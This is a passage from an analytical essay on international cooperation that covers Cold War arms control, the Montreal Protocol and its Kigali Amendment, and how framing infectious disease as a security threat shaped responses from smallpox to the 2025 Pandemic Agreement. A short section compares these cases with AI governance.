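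Brandt's gains in relations between the two German states lasted. When relations between the superpowers collapsed in the early 1980s, the two states kept up their trade and visits, and a conservative government in Bonn backed large loans to East Germany. In 1986 the Helsinki countries agreed that no host could refuse inspections of its military exercises. The Soviet Union had never before accepted such inspections on its own territory. A year later Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan agreed to destroy all their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

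It is hard to say how much Ostpolitik contributed to this. Its admirers argue that it made the West look less threatening to the generation of officials who advised Gorbachev. Reagan's admirers credit American military pressure, and the Soviet economy was in trouble in either case. At most, one can safely claim that two decades of contact made it easier for Gorbachev to act on a decision he had other reasons to make.

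### Fear, interest and inspection

Of these agreements, the hotline and the partial test ban depended most on a sense of common danger. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both seen how a war might start by accident, and children in both countries were drinking milk contaminated by fallout. These dangers were specific, and neither leader needed to accept a general claim about the fate of humanity. Baruch's experience suggests that such a claim achieves little without a more immediate reason to act.

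The non-proliferation treaty and Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons required only self-interest, since the superpowers wanted fewer nuclear rivals and Nixon wanted to discard a weapon he considered useless. In Ostpolitik and at Helsinki, the two sides wanted different things and could trade them. Most of these governments kept describing each other as threats, so such descriptions do not by themselves make agreement impossible. They did make some agreements harder, especially those that required one side to open its territory or disarm first.

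Verification mattered most where a government could cheat secretly and gain a lot by it. A hotline hardly needed verification, and atmospheric nuclear tests were easy to detect. Biological weapons agreements needed it badly, but compliance was hard to check, and the Soviet Union cheated. Even accepting inspection was not enough if the two sides were unwilling to agree on other terms. The United States and the Soviet Union both endorsed some form of inspection in late 1946 but were no closer to a treaty.

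By 1987 the two sides did have that will, and missiles were something they could count. Under the missile treaty, each side's inspectors lived outside one of the other's factories, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had rejected inspection as the main safeguard because atomic material was too easy to divert. Missiles were much easier to check because they were several metres long and left the factory through a guarded gate.

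## The ozone layer: a shared danger with affordable substitutes

The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, in 1987, the same year they agreed to destroy a class of missiles. Every country has since joined, and members have phased out 99.5% of the substances that destroy ozone, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Officials presented ozone loss as a danger to everyone, so the treaty is probably the best evidence that a shared-risk framing can lead to binding rules, although this danger was also unusually cheap to remove.

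### From spray cans to the ozone hole

Ozone is a form of oxygen that collects in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying it. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they do not burn, poison people or react with much. This stability also lets them drift up to the stratosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom (Cl), which attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

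Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and reacts again, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs also stay in the air for decades, and some for a century, so if governments waited for visible harm before acting, the harm would continue long after they acted.

According to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), Americans used almost half of the world's CFCs in the mid-1970s. Many people stopped buying spray cans that contained them, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans. Companies switched to pumps and other propellants at little cost. Canada, Norway and Sweden passed similar bans. The European Community, whose chemical companies exported a large part of their output, only trimmed its use of CFCs in spray cans and capped its factories' capacity to make them.

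These two groups then negotiated under Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme. Richard Benedick, who later became the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that each side wanted the other to adopt the policy it already had. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore included no cuts. Its signatories promised to do research, share information, and keep talking about a protocol that would set limits.

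Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly 40% since the 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists did not settle its cause until after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. The encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol* describes how governments nevertheless moved quickly from asking for more research to precautionary regulation.

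DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In September 1986 it came out in favor of international limits. Its managers thought they could sell substitutes within about five years if regulation raised the price of CFCs enough to pay for developing them. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make it act under American law, and the managers also feared that without international limits, the United States would regulate alone and leave the market to European competitors.

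DuPont, however, wanted to limit the growth of CFCs but not yet to abolish them. In early March 1988 its chairman still told senators that the evidence did not justify large cuts. Later that month a panel of scientists found that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. This larger change of position came six months after the treaty, so it can't explain the treaty.

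### The fight in Reagan's cabinet

The State Department and the EPA wanted to phase out as much as 95% of CFCs over time. In early 1987, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from several other departments questioned whether the science justified this. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) documents the dispute using declassified records. One White House aide warned that the administration could end up allied with Germany's Green Party. The press reported that Hodel had recommended hats, sunglasses and sun lotion instead of a treaty. *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* reproduces a Herblock cartoon that appeared soon afterwards.

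Secretary of State George Shultz replied that a reversal would damage American credibility. His department also pointed out that without a treaty, the courts would probably force the EPA to cut CFCs in the United States alone, which was what American companies feared most. So even officials who cared little about the ozone layer had a commercial reason to want other countries bound by the same rules.

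The treaty's supporters then got help from the President's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out skeptical. In the memo *Ozone Background Paper*, Moore (1987), one of the council's three members, estimated the value to the United States of a freeze followed by a 20% cut, and then of a further 30% cut.

| Step | American deaths from skin cancer avoided | Benefit (1987 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
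| Freeze and 20% cut | 992,900 | $1,328 billion |
| Further 30% cut | 78,700 | $106 billion |

The deaths are among people alive in 1987 or born by 2075. Moore estimated that the freeze and 20% cut would cost at most $13 billion, so the benefits were about 100 times the cost. The further cut had a much smaller ratio of benefits to cost, but Moore thought it was probably still worthwhile.

Both benefit figures come to about $1.3 million for each death avoided. Moore left out other health problems, such as cataracts, and all damage to crops and wildlife, which made the estimate cautious. But Moore also assumed that people would not protect themselves better from the sun, although measures such as Hodel's hats would have reduced the number of deaths. Even if the benefits of the freeze and 20% cut had been a tenth of Moore's estimate, they would still have been ten times the cost.

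Reagan wrote in his diary on June 18 that he did not yet "have the answers". Six days later he initialled every option the State Department and the EPA supported. Nobody knows exactly what persuaded him. Benedick gives most of the credit to Shultz. Reagan's own skin cancers, removed in 1985 and 1987, may also have influenced him, as may the Iran-Contra scandal, which had weakened his conservative advisers. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, told TIME that Reagan became more supportive once it was clear that business backed the treaty and that there was a market for alternatives.

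### How the treaty works

Delegates adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% and finally by 50% by the late 1990s. Each country works out its consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports,

with each substance weighted by how much ozone it destroys. Officials could get these numbers from a limited number of chemical plants and from customs records, so they never had to count refrigerators. The Soviet Union, which had resisted large cuts, got permission to count factories that it was already building under its five-year plan.

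The members can tighten the rules without writing a new treaty. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists report to them regularly, and a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for substances the treaty already covers. The decision binds even countries that voted against it, although in practice members have decided by consensus. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. A government could therefore accept modest cuts in 1987, while much was still uncertain, and expect stricter ones if the evidence of harm grew stronger or substitutes got cheaper.

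Members also restrict trade in CFCs, and in some products that contain them, with countries outside the treaty. As more countries joined, staying out became more expensive because an outside country's exporters lost customers and its factories lost suppliers. The restrictions also prevented CFC producers from escaping the rules by moving to a country that had not signed.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used few CFCs ten extra years to comply. China and India still did not join at first. Each hoped to put refrigerators in many millions of homes, and the CFCs needed for them would have undone much of what other countries achieved. Both governments argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay for the solution.

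In London in 1990, members created the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. President George H. W. Bush's administration had initially refused to contribute, partly because it feared that poorer countries would ask for similar help with climate change. The fund began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money.

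### Why acting alone would have paid

Many international problems resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by letting others make the sacrifice, so everyone ends up worse off than if all had acted. The economist Scott Barrett argues that ozone was different, and Sunstein, a legal scholar, builds on Barrett's work. The EPA estimated the value of the treaty to the United States in billions of 1985 dollars, under different assumptions from Moore's:

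| | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States complies alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All members comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

The United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent on cutting ozone-depleting chemicals, even if no other country had acted. Cuts by other countries were worth another $2.2 trillion to it, at no extra cost. This explains why Washington was willing to act and worked hard to get others to join. The money it later paid into the Multilateral Fund was tiny by comparison.

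Sunstein concludes that expected costs and benefits to Americans explain why the United States supported the Montreal Protocol but rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change ten years later. Leading estimates suggested that Kyoto would cost the country much more than it would gain.

Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, disputes the lesson Sunstein draws about cost-benefit analysis. The dates support Grundmann, at least for the origins of the American position. The State Department and the EPA were already calling for a 95% reduction in February 1987, three months before Moore's memo. The memo helped defend a policy that these officials had chosen for other reasons. However, a government can know that a policy is cheap and valuable before an economist estimates its costs and benefits, and officials had already learned from the American experience with spray cans that reductions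 could be both.

*Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects to relying on national totals of costs and benefits, because they do not show who pays and who profits. Companies with a lot to lose can often block a policy that would benefit the country as a whole. This obstacle was smaller than usual for CFCs because the largest producer expected to sell the substitutes.

Some economists concluded that the treaty added little because it only formalized CFC cuts that governments already intended to make. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* reaches the opposite conclusion by projecting emissions from how countries behaved before the treaty and comparing them with what the treaty required. That conclusion is more convincing for the later, deeper cuts and for countries such as China and India, which would hardly have acted so early without money and the threat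 of trade restrictions.

### Did the shared-risk framing produce the treaty?

Governments never really securitized ozone loss. Diplomats, environmental officials and chemical companies handled it without calling in the military or naming an enemy. The Montreal Protocol's preamble used risk-based language, describing precautionary measures to protect health and the environment, and Reagan called the agreement a "model of cooperation". Nathan Sears counts ozone as a partial success of macrosecuritization because the danger was so large, but officials argued about it as a question of health and industry.

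*Ozone Discourses* (1994), by the political scientist Karen Litfin, makes the best case for the importance of framing. Litfin points out that scientists still disagreed about the size of the danger in 1987, so consensus on the facts cannot explain the treaty. In Litfin's account, officials and scientists, many of them at the EPA and NASA, changed the question from whether CFCs had been shown to reduce ozone to how much chlorine could safely be added to the atmosphere when it would stay there for a century. This turned uncertainty from a reason to wait into a reason to stop. The negotiators had agreed to leave the ozone hole out of their calculations because nobody could explain it, but Litfin thinks the hole made the second question much more persuasive.

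This account explains why governments acted in 1987 instead of waiting a few more years for proof, but it explains less well why they disagreed. British and French officials read the same science as the Americans and faced the same danger, yet the European Community resisted deep cuts during the negotiations. Its producers depended on exports and were behind DuPont in developing substitutes. Governments' positions followed industrial interests more closely than they followed descriptions of the risk.

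Climate change is a second test, because governments have described it as a danger to all humanity at least as often as they did ozone loss, yet the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer replying to Sunstein, warns that the two problems differ in too many ways to compare simply, and doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable. Those objections are fair, but many of the differences are about cost. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) estimates that a full phase-out of CFCs would cost the United States about $2.0 billion a year and the world about $6.3 billion, in 1990 dollars. Replacing coal and oil would have been far more expensive.

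The two explanations also depend on each other. DuPont had no reason to develop a more expensive gas while customers could buy the old one, so affordable substitutes were partly a result of the decision to regulate. People who feared for the ozone layer pushed governments to regulate, and *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) credits citizens and company leaders along with the treaty. But if chemists had not already known of promising replacements, the same fear would probably have led to a much weaker treaty. The shared-risk framing led governments to negotiate early, and the low cost of substitutes mostly determined how much they agreed to.

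### Catching the CFC-11 factories

Members reported that by 2010 they had stopped producing CFC-11, which was mainly used to make foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues showed that someone was still making it. Sunlight destroys about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year, but old foam and refrigerators leak more into it, so scientists expected the total to fall steadily by a little under 1% a year. After 2012 it fell only about half as fast, and leaks from old products could not easily explain the difference.

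In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with weather models that showed where the air had come from. Eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, which explained between 40% and 60% of the global increase. Investigators from an environmental group had also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative.

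Chinese officials at first doubted that the country could account for so much, but they inspected factories and closed illegal producers. By 2019 emissions from the region had fallen to roughly their earlier level. No foreign inspector had to enter a Chinese factory, so *a*, the least access that would satisfy the other members in the inequality from the nuclear negotiations, was close to zero. China could also correct the problem without appearing to give in to Washington, because scientists in several countries had raised the complaint and it concerned a treaty with nearly 200 members.

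The method works only where someone is measuring. The source of much of the remaining CFC-11 increase is unknown because large parts of the world have no monitoring station nearby. According to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warned in September 2026 that the ability to track ozone recovery was disappearing. Members discussed new stations in November but could not agree on the arrangements. They also cannot yet explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reports imply.

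### Kigali and the recovery of the ozone layer

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but warm the climate. At a June 2013 summit where the two sides also argued about Chinese hacking, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together to reduce HFCs through the Montreal Protocol. Their agreement removed a major obstacle, and in 2016 the protocol's members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which gave China until 2024 to freeze its use of HFCs and India until 2028. American chemical companies supported the amendment because they had newer gases to sell, much as DuPont had thirty years earlier.

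By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. The precedent is encouraging because the United States and China cooperated on a shared danger while quarrelling about security, although the gases had almost no military importance.

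The latest complete UN assessment, WMO/UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), found that the amount of ozone-destroying substances in the air was still falling. It projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). Scientists will publish the next full assessment at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*. The ozone hole was small in 2025. In 2026 it was the seventh largest since 1979, which the Ozone Secretariat (2026) attributes mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica.

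An old exemption may slow the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty does not restrict ozone-destroying substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, project that 3.6% will escape. This could delay recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* (2026). Members can still restrict these substances, because the treaty allows for revision.

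### Which of these conditions AI shares

AI resembles CFCs most in having few producers. A few dozen companies at most made nearly all the world's CFCs. Even fewer build the most capable AI models, mostly in the United States and China, and Nvidia and TSMC dominate the supply of advanced chips. A small number of governments could therefore start an agreement. But anyone who has downloaded an AI model can copy it for almost nothing, while producing more CFCs required a chemical plant.

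The most important difference from the ozone case is that AI has no cheap substitute. People who buy a refrigerator do not care which gas is inside, as long as it keeps food cold. But the ability that makes an AI model dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, is often what customers and armies want. However, some safeguards, such as a month of testing before release or a list of incidents to report, cost very little compared with giving up a model. The Montreal Protocol also began with steps that companies could afford.

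Acting alone is also riskier with AI than it was with ozone. When the United States cut its use of CFCs, it gave the Soviet Union no military advantage. The nearest exception was halons, which armed forces used to put out fires in aircraft and tanks, and in 1987 governments froze these rather than cutting them. A country that limits its most capable AI models may fear that its rival will overtake it, so the costs in a table like the EPA's would have to include the loss of a lead. Securing a company's own AI agents is closer to the ozone case, because it protects people at home whatever the rival does.

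Air sampling can detect emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals, but no similar test can show who is training a dangerous AI model. Officials can count chips and measure electricity use, but a data center that trains such a model looks much like one that recommends videos, and a company can rent computing power abroad. Verifying an AI agreement that limited training would therefore require much more access than verifying the ozone treaty did. AI also lacks a single measure, like the ozone level, that scientists everywhere can use to tell whether the danger is growing.

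DuPont accepted a treaty partly because it expected the US government to regulate CFCs anyway. AI companies face less of this pressure because Trump has attacked state AI laws and rejected strong regulation. Several of their leaders have still asked for rules, but a company that expects no rules at home has less to gain from an international agreement that binds its competitors.

The ozone treaty's trade restrictions are the part of it most like current AI policy, but they applied to any country outside the treaty and ended when that country joined. There is no agreement China could sign to have American chip controls lifted. Biden's worldwide licensing rule came closer to the ozone treaty's approach, because it set conditions that other countries could meet, but it excluded China. Beijing would probably want chips in return for joining an AI agreement, just as it wanted money and technology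 in 1990 in return for joining the ozone treaty.

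## Infectious disease: what security language gained and cost

Governments have sometimes treated infectious disease as a technical health task and sometimes as a security threat, so the two framings can be compared. The ozone layer does not allow this comparison because governments never really treated ozone loss as a security matter. Security language brought money, soldiers and the attention of presidents to disease. It also gave governments a reason to keep medicines for their own people and made poorer countries suspicious of requests to share samples of new viruses.

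### Smallpox: a health task during the Cold War

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home in the 1930s, but travellers kept bringing it back from Asia. WHO's members agreed the next year but provided little money. They approved a serious budget only in 1966, by a margin of two votes, because many delegates doubted that eradication was possible.

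An American doctor, Donald Henderson, ran the larger program from Geneva. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States paid for campaigns in 20 countries of West and Central Africa. Vaccinators first tried to reach everybody, then found they could stop an outbreak with far fewer doses by searching for patients and vaccinating the people around them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

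Officials in both superpowers described smallpox as a health problem with a technical solution, which helped keep the program out of their quarrels. But smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate, because the virus infects only humans, its rash is hard to miss, and one vaccination protects for years. In the late 1960s the United States was spending about $150 million a year to vaccinate its own people and check travellers, more than all the foreign money that went into the 13-year program. Eradication, like the first cuts in CFCs, would therefore have paid off for the United States even if the country had covered the whole foreign share.

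The two governments did not have to trust each other to do this. While Soviet vaccine was saving lives in India, the Soviet military was producing smallpox as a weapon.

### AIDS at the Security Council

In January 2000 the United States used its turn as president of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on AIDS in Africa. The Council had never before discussed a disease as a threat to peace. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that in the previous year AIDS had killed about ten times as many Africans as war. In July the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1308, warning that the epidemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security".

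The resolution's practical measures were modest. As *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines* notes, it concerned the effect of AIDS on peacekeeping, and the Council mainly asked for training and voluntary testing for peacekeepers. Most UN agencies continued to describe AIDS as a matter of health, development and human rights. The meeting was a securitizing move that its audience only partly accepted.

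The political scientist Stefan Elbe weighed the benefits and dangers of framing HIV/AIDS as a security issue in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006). Security language could raise awareness and money, but Elbe argued that it also shifts the response to the disease from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, which can override the civil liberties of people with HIV. It ties aid to the donor's national interest, so the aid may stop when that interest changes. Governments can use it to justify treating soldiers and elites first. People who hear that a disease is an overwhelming threat may also find it harder to accept neighbours who have it. Elbe concluded that securitization theory cannot settle whether the benefits outweigh these harms.

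Spending on AIDS in poorer countries rose roughly fivefold between 2001 and 2005, but it is hard to say how much the security argument added to the effects of compassion and cheaper drugs. President George W. Bush introduced the largest new program, in 2003, as "a work of mercy", and Indian manufacturers had by then cut the price of a year's treatment from more than $10,000 to about $350.

Most of Elbe's fears did not come true on a large scale, since most of the money went to civilian clinics. One reason may be that companies could make enough AIDS drugs for everyone once the price had fallen, so treating patients in Zambia did not take drugs away from patients in the United States. But governments expected a shortage of influenza vaccine.

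### Indonesia withholds its flu samples

From 2004, officials feared that H5N1 bird flu would begin to spread easily between humans. It had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Abraham's *The Chronicle of a Disease Foretold* describes how influenza rose from one of the "dull but worthy" diseases to a threat to global health security, and how poorer countries with other priorities came under pressure to spend heavily on it. In 2005 President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic. Rich governments stockpiled antiviral drugs and signed advance contracts for vaccine.

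The world's factories could make at most about 500 million doses of flu vaccine a year. If each person needed two doses, that would protect 250 million people out of 6.6 billion, or fewer than 4%. Rich countries had already reserved much of the supply.

Making the vaccine required virus samples from countries that expected not to receive it. According to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, laboratories working with WHO had analyzed new flu viruses, mainly from Asia, for about 50 years. Manufacturers could use these samples for free. At the end of 2006 Indonesia, which the virus had hit hard, stopped sending its samples. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, gives two reasons. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and WHO had acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified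 versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent.

Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed "viral sovereignty", the right of a country to control access to viruses found on its territory. She also suggested that Americans might use the samples to make biological weapons. Indonesia resumed sharing some samples in September 2007, but the underlying dispute continued.

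In *Haggling over viruses*, Elbe argues that the securitization of H5N1 helped cause this dispute. Fear led governments to order more than factories could supply, and poorer countries learned from the shortage that they would go without and that their virus samples were valuable. The timing supports Elbe, since the same unequal system had run for decades without a boycott. Security language probably made an old grievance urgent. But the virus would have made the samples more valuable whatever officials had called it, and the complaint about unaffordable vaccine was fair in any case.

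The dispute led to a useful agreement, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's members adopted in 2011. Under it, countries share flu samples, and companies that want them sign a contract with WHO. A vaccine maker picks from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine or setting aside at least 10% at affordable prices. Companies that use the sample-sharing network also pay about half its running costs.

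In *One world, one health*, the virologist Malik Peiris calls the framework "a start" because it covers only influenza. Peiris also links it to the vaccine that WHO distributed to poorer countries in the 2009 swine flu pandemic. But WHO distributed that vaccine two years before the framework existed, and relied on donations that mostly arrived after the pandemic had peaked. Even the United States, a close ally of Australia, had to wait for its order because Australia required its vaccine maker to supply Australians first. Fortunately, the pandemic was much milder than governments had feared.

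### Ebola brings in the soldiers

By September 2014 Ebola was out of control in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, usually avoids working closely with armies, but its president, Joanne Liu, asked governments to send military teams trained to handle biological hazards. Two weeks later the Security Council adopted Resolution 2177, which called the outbreak "a threat to international peace and security". This was the strongest language the Council had ever used about a disease, and more than 130 countries co-sponsored the resolution. The United Nations then set up its first emergency health mission.

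This was a fairly clear case of successful securitization, and the measures were exceptional. The United States sent almost 3,000 soldiers to Liberia, and Britain sent troops to Sierra Leone. Chinese military doctors ran a treatment center in Liberia. The following year, Washington and Beijing agreed to help the African Union set up its own disease control agency.

More than 11,000 people died before the Ebola epidemic ended in 2016. American soldiers brought transport and laboratories that nobody else could supply so quickly, but the 11 treatment centers they built in Liberia treated a total of 28 Ebola patients, because new infections had fallen before most of the centers opened. Liberians had reduced infections themselves by changing how they buried the dead and by tracing contacts. Their own government had earlier used soldiers to seal off a poor district of Monrovia, and those soldiers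 shot at residents who protested, killing a teenager.

*Health security* argues that treating outbreaks as security emergencies increases investment but leads governments to put national priorities first, most notably when Ebola spread beyond its place of origin. Congress approved $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014, after a traveller from Liberia died in Texas, raising fears in the United States. Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the affected region that autumn, although the Security Council had asked countries to lift their travel restrictions.

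Cooperation between the United States and China on African health did not last either. By 2020 American officials opposed China's plan to build the African agency's headquarters because they feared Beijing would use the building to steal genetic data. The agency still did the same work, but American officials' view of China had changed.

### COVID-19: war on a virus, and on each other's story

*The Politics of Exceptionalism*, a study of COVID-19 through securitization theory, describes how disease had come to be treated as a security issue in two ways, as a danger to individual people and as a danger to "the political, economic, and strategic interests of the state". In 2020 leaders mostly treated it the second way. Xi declared a "people's war" on the virus in February, and Trump called himself a "wartime president" in March.

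The Security Council had acted on Ebola without a dissenting vote, but it took months to agree on COVID-19. On March 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a worldwide ceasefire so that medical workers could reach people in war zones. The Council did not endorse the ceasefire until July 1. The United States and China both said they supported ceasefires, and their dispute was mostly about other wording in the resolution. American diplomats first wanted it to say that the virus came from China. After Trump stopped paying WHO in April, they rejected any mention of the organization, while China insisted on one. The final resolution left WHO out.

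Each government also accused the other of causing the pandemic. Trump spoke of the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman suggested that American soldiers had brought it to Wuhan. A government accused of causing a pandemic has little reason to open its laboratories, even if it is innocent. When Australia asked for an independent inquiry, China put heavy duties on its barley and wine. WHO sent experts to Wuhan in early 2021, but Beijing rejected its plan for a second study. In 2025 WHO's advisers reported that most of the evidence pointed to animals as the source, but that they could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the data they needed.

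Security language also helped produce the vaccines. The American health and defense departments jointly ran Operation Warp Speed, which bought doses before anyone knew whether they would work, and vaccination outside trials began in the United States in December 2020. But the government reserved the early supply for its own population. COVAX, the scheme to share vaccines with poorer countries, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered fewer than half that number. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had secretly spread distrust of Chinese vaccine in the Philippines when the country had few alternatives, perhaps the clearest case of a government treating a rival's medicine as a threat.

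Hoarding also happened without talk of war. Germany's president told the public that the pandemic was "not a war", yet the European Union, whose largest member is Germany, introduced export controls on vaccines in January 2021, and Italy used them to block a shipment to Australia. Elected governments will nearly always serve their own voters first when supplies are short. The shortage matters more than security language, though such language makes the choice easier to defend.

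### The Pandemic Agreement and the American withdrawal

WHO's members negotiated a treaty to avoid a repetition. The World Health Assembly, their annual meeting, adopted the Pandemic Agreement by consensus on May 20, 2025, a day after one of its committees approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. China backed the agreement, but the United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part.

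The agreement is not yet in force because members left the hardest part for an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. No country can sign the agreement until members finish the annex, and two of its most valuable clauses are on hold until then. Under these clauses, manufacturers would have to donate at least 10% of their medical products in a pandemic and reserve another 10% for WHO at cost (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

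Members missed their first deadline and in May 2026 gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals, one from African countries and one from the European Union.

| | African "federated" model | EU "hybrid" model |
|---|---|---|
| Where samples and data stay | With the country or region that supplied them | In existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
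| When a company accepts obligations | Before it gets access | At different stages, depending on the user and the purpose |
| Main fear | Poorer countries will again share first and receive last | Rigid contracts will slow research and drive companies out of the system |

Algeria, speaking for the African countries, said in November that "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of those who provide the materials, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. The EU's negotiator calls such demands "transactional". China belongs to the Group for Equity, 33 mostly developing countries that want stronger guarantees. On AI, China similarly insists that every country has an equal right to develop the technology.

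In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that works on access to medicines, argues that withholding samples is a weak bargaining tool because companies can often find the pathogen elsewhere. Love would impose the obligations when a company asks to sell its vaccine, because governments control that step and would not have to prove which sample the company used. This seems the better design, and it could also reach American companies that sell abroad. Pakistan has answered that finding a virus "somewhere" is no substitute for timely, lawful and traceable access. Pakistan also has a point in that countries will share samples faster if they can see what they will get in return.

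After another round of talks, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported on November 13 that members still aimed to finish the annex by May 2027.

Trump ordered the US to withdraw from WHO on his first day back in office, citing its handling of COVID-19, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. An American health official repeated the charge that WHO had ignored Taiwan's early warning about Wuhan, according to the Taiwanese news article *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026). WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and lost about a quarter of its staff.

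China now pays the largest share of WHO's compulsory dues, but its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025, Beijing promised an extra $500 million over five years. A Taiwanese article found no record of payment 17 months later, though Taiwanese media may be inclined to judge Beijing harshly.

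The United States continued to oppose the agreement from outside. At the UN General Assembly, it helped block consensus on a declaration welcoming the agreement, which members passed on October 12 by 153 votes to 3. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) lists Argentina and Israel as the other opponents. The American delegate had objected to "divisive ideologies" and to references to the annex. Washington's objection was to the organization and the terms, since it did not deny that pandemics are dangerous.

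### Why a country might not share

A government with a dangerous virus on its territory has several reasons to keep quiet. *Data, disease and diplomacy* lists damage to trade, the shame of having "caused" a pandemic, commercial rights in the samples, and the fear of being unable to afford the resulting medicines. Let *p* be the chance that the country gets the medicine its sample helps to create, *V* what the medicine is worth to it, and *C* the cost of being known as the source. Leaving aside goodwill and legal duty, the government shares if

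*p* × *V* > *C*.

If *V* is 100 and *C* is 10, *p* has to be above 10%. Indonesia could hardly have expected *p* to be that high in 2006, when all the world's factories together could make enough vaccine to protect fewer than 4% of people.

Security language can affect both sides of the inequality. When rich countries stockpile, *p* falls, and when they close their borders or look for someone to blame, *C* rises. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19. Within days, dozens of governments banned flights from southern Africa, although the variant was already in Europe. Another country's health minister could reasonably conclude that reporting late is safer.

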